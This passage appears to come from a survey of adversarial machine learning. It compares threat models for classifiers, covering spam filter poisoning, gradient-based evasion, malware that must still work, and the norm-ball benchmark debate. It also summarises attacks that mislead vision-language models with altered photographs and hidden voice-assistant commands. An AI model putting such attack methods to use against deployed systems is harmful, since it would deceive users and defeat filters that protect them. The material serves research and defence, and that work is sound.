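Huang and colleagues start from Kerckhoffs's rule about secrecy and assume that attackers know the learning algorithm. They are less willing to assume that attackers know the training data, which a company may well protect for other reasons. An attacker who knows the algorithm, the features and all the data can reconstruct the classifier exactly, but a designer who plans for that attacker may be too pessimistic. They therefore assess how much each piece of knowledge helps an attacker.

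A spammer who knows only the victim's language can still send SpamBayes the whole dictionary. One who knows which words are common in email can get the same effect with a shorter list. One who can guess some of the words in a particular message can get that message blocked. When the attacker had a 50% chance of guessing each word, the damage to that message was comparable to the damage from the 90,000-word list.

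In a second case study, the attacker wants to flood a network without setting off its traffic monitor, and prepares by adding junk traffic while the monitor is training. An attacker who sees only the traffic at their own entry point can raise the share of floods that go undetected from 3.67% to 28% by increasing average traffic on the links by 10%. Huang and colleagues also model an attacker who knows all present and future traffic. They say nobody could know this, and use the case only to find the limits of the attack.

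The two studies limit the attacker differently. Spammers can write any email they like, so Huang and colleagues limit how many they insert. In the network study, each data point is a period of traffic that includes other people's traffic, so the attacker can alter many points but none of them very much. This second limit resembles a perturbation budget. It is justified here because the attacker can add traffic but cannot remove anyone else's, and adding too much would exceed the capacity of the links or reveal the attack.

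Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, turned these considerations into a general recipe, meant for designers who want to test a classifier before releasing it. The designer specifies three things:

- The goal is a quantity to maximise, which depends on the violation and its specificity. For an indiscriminate integrity attack, it could be the fraction of malicious inputs that get through.
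- The knowledge covers the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, the trained parameters and any feedback from the classifier, each assessed separately.
- The capability covers whether the attacker can reach the training data, how many inputs of each class they control, and which features they can change and how far. A change that stops malware from working doesn't count.

The designer uses these to derive the best attack available to a rational adversary, then measures the damage. Biggio and colleagues applied this method to spam filters, fingerprint and face recognition, and intrusion detection. A norm ball is one possible way to specify the adversary's capability in this framework.

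### A filter built around spammers' habits

Researchers can also derive limits on an attacker from what real attackers do. *Spam Filtering using Inexact String Matching* (Sculley, Wachman and Brodley, 2006) lists the 25 most common spellings of "Viagra" in a public collection of spam from 2005. They include Vi@gra, visagra and V1AAGRRA, and there are hundreds of rarer ones. Spammers swapped, inserted and deleted characters while keeping the word readable to customers.

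Sculley and colleagues borrowed a technique from genetics, where mutation changes sequences in the same three ways. Their filter cuts each email into short overlapping runs of characters and records which runs occur. It also records each run with its second character removed. Both "via" in "viagra" and "v1a" in "v1agra" therefore yield "va", so the two spellings still match where the spammer changed a character. A linear classifier then learns from labelled email which runs indicate spam.

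On the 2005 collection, this filter rated a randomly chosen spam message as less spam-like than a randomly chosen legitimate one about 0.02% of the time, compared with 0.4% for the median filter. But the spammers had written those emails without knowing about this filter, so the result covers only the tricks they were already using. In 2005 they also began putting their text inside attached images, which text-only filters cannot read. Defenders responded with software that extracts text from images, and spammers then added random noise to the images to defeat it. A limit based on observed attacks is realistic when it is written, but attackers can make it obsolete by changing their methods.

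### Neural networks start from a different question

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that tiny changes to an image could make a network misclassify it. Biggio and Roli (2018) recount in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, that Szegedy's group wanted to understand what networks had learned and was not thinking about attackers. The group searched for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label, expecting the background or the object's shape to change, and was surprised to find changes that people could hardly see.

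The same year, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona et al., 2013) used gradients to attack classifiers for a different reason. Two of its co-authors, Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov, had earlier built a detector for malicious PDF files, and their most aggressive attack got only 0.025% of the malicious files past it. They attributed this to the detector's nonlinear decision rule. Biggio and Roli, also co-authors, recall suspecting that the attack was too weak because it suited linear classifiers. The joint paper showed that following the gradient also defeats nonlinear classifiers, and Šrndić and Laskov later used this method to show that such PDF detectors were vulnerable.

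Szegedy's search yields a distance for each image, which is a natural measure of how sensitive a network is. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) instead fixed the distance and measured the error rate, which researchers could then try to reduce. Biggio and Roli object to judging security by the smallest change that works, because an attacker who can make larger changes will do so to make the wrong answer as certain as possible. They recommend plotting accuracy against a range of attack strengths.

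*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot et al., 2016) introduced a threat taxonomy for deep learning, organised around the attacker's goal and knowledge. It also changed the meaning of "targeted". Barreno and colleagues had called an attack targeted if the attacker cares about a particular input, but Papernot and colleagues used the word for attacks that aim for a particular wrong answer, which is now the usual meaning. An attacker who needs one specific photograph misread, but doesn't care what it is mistaken for, is making a targeted attack in the old sense and an untargeted one in the new sense. Biggio and Roli keep both ideas by using a separate term, error specificity, for the choice of wrong answer.

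Biggio and Roli complain more generally that recent papers date the whole field from 2014, ten years too late, and that researchers on deep networks kept rediscovering known results. One example is the surrogate model, which attackers train and use to prepare inputs for the real target. Biggio and his co-authors had published such attacks in 2013. Attacks using the same idea later defeated distillation, a defence that hid a network's gradients. Biggio and Roli have an interest in this history, since much of the neglected work is their own. Still, the publication dates support them, and they cite a talk in which Goodfellow also described the two discoveries as starting from different premises.

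### What the standard rules left out

In the older vocabulary, the standard rules describe an exploratory, indiscriminate attack in which all errors count equally. The distinction between integrity and availability no longer applies, because it requires one class to be harmful and another harmless. Confusing pandas with gibbons neither lets in anything dangerous nor keeps out anything useful. Barreno and colleagues had limited their analysis to two classes, noting that extending it to more was not straightforward.

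Testing a classifier alone on CIFAR-10 also leaves out the surrounding system, which the work on spam filtering took into account. Huang and colleagues ruled out some attacks on SpamBayes because they depended on users marking spam as legitimate, which users rarely do. Barreno and colleagues discuss cutting off the bounce messages that spammers can use to learn whether an email arrived.

In return, researchers got a shared task. Biggio and colleagues (2014) had complained that most earlier security evaluations covered one application, one classifier and one attack, using procedures devised for that study. Such studies were hard to compare, and researchers could still test with weak attacks in a realistic setting, as the PDF detector shows. Croce and Hein could re-test 49 defences with a single package because the claims made for those defences had the same form.

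That was a real gain, but researchers could have achieved it without ignoring the attacker's costs. They could have reported robust accuracy on a common benchmark and also asked, for each application, what causing an error would cost an attacker and what the attacker would gain. The benchmark was much easier to run, and the questions about costs have no answers for data such as CIFAR-10.

### The 2025 NIST taxonomy

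The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) now publishes a common vocabulary for the field. The current edition, also titled *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), covers both predictive models, such as classifiers, and generative ones, such as chatbots. According to the OECD's catalogue entry (2026), it organises attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

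The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues reuses much of the older scheme. Its life-cycle stage corresponds to the influence axis, since both separate attacks on training from attacks on a deployed model. Goals, knowledge and capabilities are the three parts of Biggio's framework. The keyword "evasion" covers the exploratory integrity attacks of 2006, and "data poisoning" is the modern name for causative attacks. "Privacy breach" matches a third type of security violation that Huang and colleagues added in 2011, in which the attacker extracts confidential information from the model.

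The keyword "abuse" has no counterpart on the old axes. Someone who gets a chatbot to help with a crime may not have caused a misclassification, and the spam-filter categories of false negative and false positive don't help describe what went wrong.

The OECD's list of dimensions omits specificity and cost. The scheme classifies a test of an image classifier at a perturbation bound of 8/255 as a white-box evasion attack on a deployed model, but that description leaves out what the attacker gains from the error and what it costs them to cause it.

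## Five kinds of limit on what an attacker may submit

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers into five classes by their action space, the set of inputs an attacker may submit. The limits on those inputs follow from what the attacker wants. For example, a pirate who restreams a boxing match has to show that fight, or nobody will watch, while a spammer can send any message that carries the advertisement.

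In two of the classes, the attacker receives an input x drawn at random from the data distribution and changes it. An attacker limited to indistinguishable perturbations may submit only inputs that a person cannot tell apart from x. An attacker limited to content-preserving perturbations may make any change that preserves the content of x, even a visible one. If x is a picture of a particular person, for example, the result must still clearly show that person.

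In the other three classes, the attacker can build an input from scratch. A non-suspicious input is anything a person would take for a real input. A content-constrained input is anything that contains the required content, such as any picture of a cat. Gilmer and colleagues also put payloads in this class, such as malicious code that must still work, and human perception may not matter for these. An unconstrained input can be anything.

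| Class | Starting point | What must hold | Who judges | Permitted set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Random x | No detectable difference from x | A person comparing the two | I(x) |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Random x | The content of x survives | People who see the result | C(x) |
| Non-suspicious input | None | It looks like a real input | A person who sees only the submission | N |
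| Content-constrained input | None | It contains the payload | People who receive it, or the computer that runs it | K |
| Unconstrained input | None | Nothing | Nobody | X |

I(x) and C(x) change with the starting point x, while N, K and X stay the same. For I(x) and C(x), an evaluator can average the error rate over many starting points, as in the formula for adversarial risk. A fixed set has no starting points to average over, and an attacker who finds one error anywhere in it can use that error every time. With unlimited searching, the attacker therefore succeeds either always or never, so any error rate between 0 and 100% depends on how many tries the attacker gets.

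The norm ball does not exactly match any of these sets. Gilmer and colleagues consider indistinguishable perturbation the closest match, and a small enough ball lies inside I(x). But I(x) also contains copies of x shifted by one pixel, which usually lie far outside the ball.

### Which sets contain which

A change that nobody can detect leaves the content intact, so I(x) lies inside C(x). If x shows a cat and the payload is "a cat", every picture that still shows that cat also carries the payload, so C(x) lies inside K. Everything lies inside X. This gives a chain:

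$$I(x)\subseteq C(x)\subseteq K\subseteq X$$

An attacker with a larger set of allowed inputs can do everything that an attacker with a smaller set can. A defence that stops every content-preserving attack therefore stops every indistinguishable one too. If a paper reports that its defence does better against the attacker with more freedom than against the one with less, the evaluation must have missed some attacks. Gilmer and colleagues call this hardness inversion and found several examples.

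The middle inclusion in the chain, that C(x) lies inside K, can fail. If a spammer is given a random email from the data, it will probably be about something like a meeting. Versions that preserve its content would not deliver an advertisement, so they fall outside K.

The set of non-suspicious inputs, N, does not fit into the chain. If x looks real, so does anything indistinguishable from it, so I(x) is inside N. But footage of a boxing match with a thick purple border added preserves the content and looks doctored, so it is in C(x) but not N. An ordinary photograph of a stranger looks real but does not preserve the content of x, so it is in N but not C(x). Neither set contains the other, and the same is true of N and K. A defence that works against an attacker limited to one of these sets may therefore fail against an attacker limited to another.

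Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, tried to express all five limits in one form. They borrowed the idea of a distinguisher from cryptography and defined a function D, meant to output 0 for a benign input and 1 for an adversarial one, with the abilities of a human or of a real detection system. The attacker needs an input for which D outputs 0. This form works well for non-suspicious inputs. But D receives only one input, and whether a picture still shows the right person depends on whom the original showed. Expressing I(x) or C(x) would therefore require a separate D for every starting point.

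### Matching attackers to classes

In the pay-per-view attack, a pirate streams a copyrighted broadcast of a fight, and an automated system looks for matching streams and shuts them down. The pirate can't choose which fight to stream but can alter the video in any way that viewers will tolerate, so this is a content-preserving attack. Viewers want the pirate to succeed and don't mind an odd crop or a large border. Real pirates have cropped the video and filmed television screens.

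Someone who posts compromising pictures to harass a particular person faces the same limit. The picture must get past the site's filter and still clearly show the victim. Its viewers are neither helping the attacker nor trying to catch them.

A troll who wants to get any objectionable picture onto a social network has more freedom, because they can try one picture after another. This attack is content-constrained, so a defender has to consider every illicit image as a possible starting point. Spam is also content-constrained, and an advertisement drawn from scratch as an image has no original to compare it with. Malware authors can likewise submit any program that compiles and delivers the payload.

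A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition doesn't need to deliver any content or deceive any person. The attack is therefore unconstrained, except that the thief must put something physical in front of the camera. Gilmer and colleagues cite a successful attack on the iPhone X, which used both a depth map and an ordinary image of the face.

They found no compelling example of an attacker who needed an indistinguishable perturbation. Subtlety would help in many of their scenarios, because the attacker could deny the attack or keep using it for longer. But an attacker who couldn't make an undetectable change could still make a visible one or choose a different starting point.

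Two papers from 2026 come closer to a real example. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) studies vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. People now use them to check whether news photographs are real. The attacker subtly alters a photograph so that the model identifies the content as something else, such as a different person, and gives the user a confident but false answer. In tests across six models, attacks that changed a person's apparent identity or got sexual images past a filter succeeded between 22% and 100% of the time. Zhang and colleagues argue that imperceptibility makes the harm possible, because users have no warning that the model is responding to a different image from the one they see.

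That gives the attacker good reason to be subtle, but doesn't quite require indistinguishability, because the attacker chooses the photograph and the user never sees the original. The altered version only has to look like an ordinary picture of the right person or event, which puts it in the overlap of N and K.

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) describes an attacker who spreads altered but harmless images online. When people include one in a request to an AI service, a guard model wrongly flags it as unsafe and they get no answer. The paper keeps changes imperceptible with a small L∞ budget, though people who reuse an image usually have no original to compare it with, unless it is a famous picture.

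### When one detail changes the class

An attacker might put a command to a voice assistant in a television advertisement, hoping to make the assistant buy something or switch off a security system. If somebody is in the room, the sound must not alarm them, so the attack has to be non-suspicious. But if the assistant confirms the order aloud, the listener will find out anyway, and an attacker who accepts that risk has little reason to disguise the command. If the room is empty, the attacker has no reason to disguise it. In both of these cases the attack becomes unconstrained, even though the speech recognition model is the same.

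Even when someone is listening, it is hard to say which sounds would seem suspicious. Researchers have built commands that people hear as unintelligible noise, and others that are 99% similar to a clean recording. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a brief noise might worry a listener no more than a nearly perfect copy would, depending on where the device is.

The kind of limit at a guarded checkpoint depends on what the guards do. Suppose cameras look for faces on a blocklist, while guards who don't know those faces watch for odd behaviour and make sure everyone's face is visible. Someone on the list can wear any disguise that passes for a real, mostly uncovered face, so the input must be non-suspicious. Without the guards, they could wear even a cardboard mask, and the attack would be unconstrained.

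Suppose the system admits only people on an approved list, and a guard compares each visitor with the photograph the system returns. The visitor x′ must look to the guard like the person the system has named, f(x′). The permitted set therefore depends on the classifier, unlike in any of the five kinds. An error that only a machine would make is useless to this attacker. Other researchers had fooled face recognition with printed eyeglass frames, but Gilmer and colleagues argue that an intruder would do better with a prosthetic disguise that also fools the guard. If the guard doesn't compare the faces, the attack is again non-suspicious.

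### Physical objects

Gilmer and colleagues treat physical realisation as a separate constraint that can apply on top of any of the five. If R is the set of images that real objects can produce in front of the camera, the attacker must choose an image that is both permitted and in R. The phone thief, for example, may present anything to the camera but cannot set individual pixel values.

Whether an attack is physically possible has little to do with how noticeable it is. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) notes that attacks on real objects have often dropped the limit on the size of the change, because camera distortions make the image hard to optimise. The resulting patterns were obvious and sometimes strange. The paper also reports physical examples within a small L∞ budget that reduced a classifier's accuracy to zero.

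### A malware file and its feature vector

Malware has to satisfy a constraint like R, because the attacker must submit a working program. Many detectors first convert the program into a list of numbers called a feature vector. DREBIN, a detector for Android malware, uses a 1 or a 0 to record whether an app contains each of thousands of components, such as permissions and web addresses. An attacker can easily find a vector that DREBIN accepts by flipping entries, but then needs an app that has this vector, and there may not be one. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call the search for such an app the inverse feature-mapping problem.

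Suppose a detector adds up the weights of an app's components and flags the app if the total is above zero. A malicious app scores 0.5. A web address has a weight of −1, so marking it as present in the detector's input would lower the score to −0.5. But to put the address into a working app, the attacker also has to add code that uses it, and that code needs a permission with a weight of 0.8. The resulting app scores 0.3, so the detector still flags it. Pierazzi and colleagues use the term "side-effect features" for unwanted additions like this permission.

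They list four constraints on attacks that change the program itself:

- The attacker can make only certain edits, such as adding code without removing any.
- The program must still do what the attacker built it to do.
- It must look plausible to a person who inspects it.
- The changes must survive routine processing, such as a tool that strips out unused code.

The second constraint is the payload limit described by Gilmer and colleagues, and the third is their non-suspicious limit. A malware author may face both, or only the payload limit if no analyst looks at the file.

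These constraints may make a successful attack impossible. *Phantomware* (2026) uses V(m) for the set of all variants of a malicious program m that still work. If the detector flags every program in V(m), no attack algorithm can succeed. So a detector can be secure against this attacker without classifying every conceivable input correctly, although nobody can check every program in V(m) one by one.

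Pierazzi and colleagues also prove that an adversarial program exists only if some change to the feature vector, within the feature-space constraints, fools the detector. If the detector withstands all such changes, no adversarial program exists. The perturbation game has no theorem of this kind for attacks outside the ball. But the result holds only if the constraints allow every change to the vector that real edits to a program can produce, and a small norm ball may not allow them all.

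Pierazzi and colleagues attacked Sec-SVM, a version of DREBIN whose designers spread its weights more evenly so that attackers have to change more features. They did have to change more of them, but every app that their software could modify without an error evaded detection. Modifying an app usually took less than 100 seconds. They conclude that counting changed features had overestimated the defence's robustness.

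A success rate like this should count only apps that still work as intended, which is hard to verify. No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave the same way, so researchers have to rely on tests. Pierazzi and colleagues installed and ran each modified app on an emulator, and acknowledged that these runs could not cover everything the app does.

Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) re-ran the attack on DREBIN with stricter tests in *DroidBreaker*. The published code built only 4 of 100 apps, and none of the 4 ran properly. After two repairs to the code, none of the 50 apps they ran crashed, but only 32 (according to their results table; their text gives 38) still made the same monitored calls to Android as the originals. The other apps would not count as successes under a strict payload limit. Such tests can also fail apps that still work. Scano and colleagues blame the tracing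 software for two of their own attack's four failures.

### The MNIST test

Gilmer and colleagues tested a norm-ball defence against a content-preserving attacker. They used Mądry and colleagues' network for classifying the handwritten digits of MNIST, which had been trained to withstand L∞ changes of up to 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Many researchers had tried and failed to break the network within that limit.

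The new rule was that the image must still clearly show the original digit. Gilmer and colleagues defined the foreground as every pixel brighter than 0.7, plus every pixel within two horizontal or vertical steps of one. The attacker could not change the foreground but could set every other pixel to any value. The network's accuracy fell to 0%.

They also tried an attack that needs no knowledge of the model. It draws a line across the digit in a random direction, submits the image, and tries another line if the model still classifies the digit correctly. The median number of queries needed to find an error was 6. If every line had the same chance of success, about one in eight or nine would work.

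Gilmer and colleagues were not surprised by the 0%, since nobody had designed the network for this attacker. The more important result is that the changes were large in every Lp norm. A ball big enough to include them would also include images of other digits, so a classifier that gave the same answer throughout the ball would get some images wrong. Raising ε therefore cannot make this defence work against content-preserving attacks.

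### Why no formula decides whether content survives

The foreground rule was good enough for this experiment, but it doesn't define content preservation. It allows an attacker to draw a second digit next to the first, which could leave a person unsure of the answer. It also forbids harmless changes, such as shifting the digit slightly left. For photographs, Gilmer and colleagues imagine that an attacker would mark out the background of each image by hand. They know of no obvious function that decides in general whether a change preserves content.

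The content an attacker must preserve depends on the attacker's goal. Cropping out a person's face might not matter in a pirated film, but it would defeat the purpose of a picture meant to harass that person. A function that compares only the original and altered images cannot distinguish these cases. Other fields have the same problem and set their own rules. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020) lists several, including that altered text must keep its meaning and that an altered denial-of-service attack must still deny service.

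Some of the best measures of similarity between images are neural networks, so an attacker who can search for images that fool the classifier can also search for images that fool the measure. Researchers later proved that a distance measure aligned with human judgement is as hard to build as the classifier.

People can judge the images instead. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, define two conditions. An altered image preserves the meaning of the original if people most often give both the same label. This is looser than content preservation, since a picture of a different cat would keep the label "cat". An altered image is imperceptible if people's average rating of how modified it looks is within a set tolerance of their average rating for real images. This is close to what Gilmer and colleagues call non-suspicious, because people do not need to compare the image with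 its original.

Fazlija and colleagues tested six attacks with 346 participants. Three changed an image's colours, and three used diffusion models, a type of image generator. Researchers call such attacks "unrestricted" because they have no Lp limit on the pixels. They are still supposed to leave the image looking unmodified, but none of the six did. The team also tried OpenAI's GPT-4o as a cheaper first check, and it consistently flagged the images from only four of the attacks.

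The study needed more than 34,000 ratings for about 10,000 images, and an attack algorithm may try thousands of versions of a single image. A computable rule therefore has to guide the search, and people can judge only the final images.

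## The 2018 argument that the rules should follow real threats

The norm ball is easy to compute and easy to search, unlike most of the sets that describe what real attackers may submit. Gilmer and colleagues accept that this makes it convenient for research, but they argue that convenience cannot support a claim about security. Their argument has four steps:

1. Papers on perturbation defences claim that their methods make machine learning systems more secure.
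2. Such a claim needs at least one plausible attacker who would have to obey the rules of the test.
3. The attackers these papers mention could ignore the standard rules, or could get what they want more easily in some other way.
4. Researchers should therefore either model a real threat or present their work as machine learning rather than security.

Gilmer and colleagues quote papers that call small perturbations a "major security concern" and a "great security danger". They do not object to research on small perturbations for other purposes, such as improving accuracy or imitating biological vision.

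The demand for a plausible attacker is compatible with cryptographers' use of unrealistically strong adversaries. In the indistinguishability game, the adversary picks both messages, which few eavesdroppers can do. This is acceptable because a scheme that withstands a stronger adversary also withstands a weaker one. The standard rules for adversarial examples also give attackers an unrealistic advantage, complete knowledge of the model, but they confine attackers to a ball around an image they did not choose. Most real attackers have more freedom than that. Only the confinement undermines a claim of security, and it is what Gilmer and colleagues object to.

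### Five stories about attackers

The most common example in the defence papers is an attacker who makes small changes to a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it and crash. This attacker could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Knocking it down takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Car designers already have to handle missing and misleading signs, because wind blows signs over and shops sell T-shirts with road signs printed on them. The changes to the stop signs that researchers had built were far from subtle, and count as small only under the L0 norm. Carlini and colleagues also use the road sign example, but say in a footnote that real adversaries may have little financial motive to harm self-driving cars.

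People notice a fallen sign and put it back up, while a sign that looks normal to them could mislead cars for weeks. Gilmer and colleagues concede that subtlety would sometimes strengthen the attack. But an attacker who wants subtlety can use any sticker or scratch that passes for ordinary wear, and most of these changes lie far outside a small norm ball.

The second story is about malware. At least two papers proposed to protect malware detectors from attackers who change a limited number of entries in a program's feature vector. Malware authors have no reason to limit how many entries they change. Sophisticated ones already write viruses that encrypt their payload and randomise the code that decrypts it. They also would not start from a malicious program drawn at random from the training distribution.

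For face recognition, the papers cited the printed eyeglass frames. As in the checkpoint example, an intruder who has to pass a guard would do better with a disguise that also fools the guard, and without a guard the intruder doesn't need to keep the changes small.

The licence plate scenario comes closest to the standard rules. A driver who wants to avoid traffic camera tickets must start from the car's own plate and has a reason to keep it looking normal in case the police stop the car. But people can review the camera's photographs, and anyone who gets a ticket by mistake can challenge it in court, so causing a misread mainly ensures that a person checks the plate. A clear spray that overexposes photographs, a retractable cover or some fake mud would also stop the human reviewer from reading it.

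The last attacker alters a cheque so that a bank's machine reads a larger amount than the one written on it. A teller who compares the image with the transaction will see the mismatch and reverse the payment. The attacker may do better with traditional forgery, which might also fool the teller.

These rebuttals are brief, and five weak scenarios do not prove that every attacker can ignore the rules. Gilmer and colleagues describe their scenarios as sketches and accept that a realistic case might turn up. The doctored news photographs of 2026 come closer to one than any of the five. Still, whoever claims a security benefit should name the attacker. Gilmer and colleagues knew of no applied work under the standard rules that analysed the threats to a real system and tried to secure it.

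### The test set attack

In the test set attack, the attacker submits unmodified inputs until the model gets one wrong. Every defence that Gilmer and colleagues surveyed is vulnerable to this attack, because they all make some errors on clean test data.

The attacker's effort depends only on the clean error rate. If a fraction e of inputs cause errors, the attacker needs 1/e tries on average and succeeds within k tries with probability

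$$1-(1-e)^k$$

Among the CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel compared, the best undefended classifier misclassifies 0.5% of clean images, while the model with the highest robust accuracy misclassifies 6.4%. The attacker needs about 200 tries on average to find an error in the undefended model and about 16 in the defended one. With 20 tries, the chance of success is 10% against the undefended model and 73% against the defended one. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that researchers should assume a defence makes a system less secure if it raises the error rate on clean data.

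That conclusion is too general. Clean errors already count against a model's robust accuracy, so a designer who expects attackers with full knowledge of the model would still choose the defended one. The defended model classifies about 75% of images correctly under attack, whereas undefended classifiers usually score close to zero. The test set attack changes the choice when attackers cannot compute perturbations, can try many inputs, and will accept any error. The troll who wants to post any objectionable picture on a social network fits this description, but the pirate, who has only one boxing match to stream, does not. Failed attempts can also be punished, since a social network might ban a user after the first prohibited upload.

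People with no training find errors this way. Gilmer and colleagues collected posts about Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog. Users had fooled it with a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume.

### Goodfellow's dissent

Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagrees with the others in a subsection of his own. They hold that a classifier should be easier to attack if it makes mistakes over a larger volume of inputs. He replies that the volume of errors is mostly irrelevant. For security, he cares whether attackers can find the errors easily, repeat them reliably and use them against other models. His example is the fast gradient sign method, which picks out a single point in each norm ball. That point has no volume, yet most undefended models misclassify it with very high probability.

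Errors that are rare on test data can still be easy to find. Gilmer and colleagues cite an experiment on a synthetic high-dimensional dataset in which an adversary could reliably find errors even though the model was wrong on fewer than one test input in 100 million. An attacker who only tried random test inputs would need more than 100 million tries on average.

In his lecture that same summer, Goodfellow says that between two models with the same volume of errors, he would prefer the one that is less confident when it is wrong, or whose mistakes are harder to find, less valuable to an attacker, or less likely to transfer from related models. He would also prefer some randomness, so that the model does not make the same mistake every time it sees the same input. Much of this is the older concern with the effort and resources an attack requires, which robust accuracy does not measure.

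Goodfellow's objection weakens the argument that errors on clean inputs imply insecurity, but it doesn't justify the standard rules. He agrees that researchers should approximate the conditions a model will actually face. Clean accuracy is the right measure for a system that is never attacked, and accuracy under attack is right for one that always is, but most systems fall somewhere in between.

### A defence worth using above 7.1%

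Suppose that a share p of a model's inputs comes from attackers. Its overall accuracy is then

$$(1-p)\times\text{clean accuracy}+p\times\text{accuracy under attack}$$

In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) plotted this for three models trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. One model had no defence, another, M-PGD, used adversarial training on a mixture of clean and attacked images, and the third used the new method, adversarial logit pairing. Logits are the raw scores a network computes for each class before converting them to probabilities. Ordinary adversarial training teaches a model to label both a picture of a cat and an attacked copy of it as cats. Logit pairing also penalises the model for giving the two pictures different logits, which teaches it to treat them as versions of the same picture.

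Under attacks with an L∞ budget of 16/255, the undefended model got 0.7% of images right, M-PGD 3.9% and logit pairing 27.9%. All these attacks were targeted at a particular wrong class, because an untargeted attack on ImageNet might only make a model confuse two similar breeds of dog. Logit pairing's clean accuracy was 72%, slightly lower than the undefended model's.

The new defence beats no defence only if p is above 7.1%. If a defence loses c points of clean accuracy and gains r points under attack, the two models tie at

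$$p=\frac{c}{c+r}$$

Here r is 27.2, so a threshold of 7.1% implies that c was about 2.08. A system attacked on 2% of its inputs would classify more of its inputs correctly without the defence. M-PGD is not the best choice at any value of p, although it beats logit pairing on clean images and beats the undefended model under attack.

Goodfellow acknowledged that the plot treats all errors as equally harmful and assumes that p is the same for every model, although attackers may prefer a weaker target. The results also depend on the attack used, and he warned that a smarter one could lower any of the models' scores.

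The next month, *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) reported such an attack. Kannan and colleagues had used attacks of at most ten steps. Engstrom and colleagues found that raising the number of steps in the released evaluation code from 20 to 100 reduced accuracy significantly. They then ran projected gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps within the same budget of 16/255, which cut accuracy to 0.6% and produced the attacker's chosen wrong class 98.6% of the time. The errors were still there, but logit pairing had made the loss bumpier around some images, so gradient descent took longer to find them.

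Replacing 27.9% with 0.6% removes the case for the defence. If the undefended model falls to zero under the stronger attack, r is 0.6 and the share of attackers needed to justify the defence rises from 7.1% to about 78%. If the undefended model keeps its 0.7%, no share of attackers would justify it. This calculation is rough because Engstrom and colleagues tested the models released with the code, and Kannan and colleagues told them that the published figures came from different, unreleased models. A later evaluation, *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018), reached the conclusion stated in its title.

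The 7.1% threshold also applies only to attackers who stay within the norm ball. If 10% of a system's inputs come from attackers but most of them ignore that limit, p may be well below 7.1%. Kannan and colleagues called the norm-bounded attacker a simplification that suits benchmarks, and warned that their defence was not yet enough to secure a real system.

### Is norm-ball robustness necessary for security?

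Carlini and colleagues, including Goodfellow, defended the standard rules by arguing that a model that fails inside the norm ball will "almost certainly" fail against realistic attackers too. If they are right, norm-ball robustness is necessary for security, and it makes sense to work on it first.

The claim is convincing for a pirate who has full access to the matching system and can set every pixel of the stream. A tiny change leaves the boxing match watchable, so the pirate can use any error inside the ball. In general, though, the inference holds only if the attacker can find the input where the model fails, can submit it, and gains something from it.

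A malware author may be unable to submit a perturbed feature vector that fools a detector, because there may be no working program with those features. A detector that flags every working variant of a malicious program could therefore fail a norm-ball test in feature space and still be secure against the program's author. This means norm-ball robustness is not strictly necessary for security.

Finding the error can be just as hard. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detectors, argues that real attackers cannot see a deployed detector's gradients and that these systems were not designed for outsiders to query. The detectors' features are also highly correlated, which further limits the inputs an attacker can produce. Transfer between models weakens the argument about access, but attackers still have to turn their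 inputs into real network traffic.

"Almost certainly" is a reasonable guess about image classifiers that accept digital files from anyone, but a poor general rule. It is also little help in deciding what to do next, because a necessary condition is a good place to start only if the methods that satisfy it also help with the rest of the problem. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network passed the test within the norm ball but still had 0% accuracy once the attacker could change the background.

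### The norm ball as a toy problem

Goodfellow and his co-authors meant the norm ball to be a toy problem that was easy to evaluate. In the lecture he calls it "the drosophila of adversarial machine learning", after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is easy to breed. He had hoped that a simple method would do well on the points researchers can label, without being designed for them, and would then also do well on points they can't label.

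By 2018 he was calling the outcome disappointing. The best results came from training directly on the quantity the benchmark measures, and these defences did not generalise outside the ball. Other researchers had broken the MNIST network just by measuring the attacker's budget with a different norm, L1, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. Certified defences had the same limitation.

Goodfellow still saw promise in methods that never train on attacked images. One of these, logit squeezing, penalises a model for producing large logits. On MNIST, Kannan and colleagues combined it with random noise during training and measured 86.4% accuracy under attack, against 93.2% for adversarial training. The combination needed far less computation because it did not require attacking every training image. Later findings about logit pairing are a reason for caution here too, since a method can score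 well by making errors harder for a gradient attack to find.

A toy problem can be worth studying even when its solutions don't transfer. Carlini and colleagues give two motives for defence research that involve no attacker. The first is to find rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, while a deliberate search may find it quickly. The second is to measure how far machines are from human abilities, since small perturbations can ruin the accuracy of models that otherwise match people. Both are good reasons to study norm balls, and Gilmer and colleagues would accept them as long as the paper doesn't present the result as security. Goodfellow adds that such basic research may later prove useful for security, though that wouldn't support a claim that a particular defence protects anyone now.

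### What real attackers do

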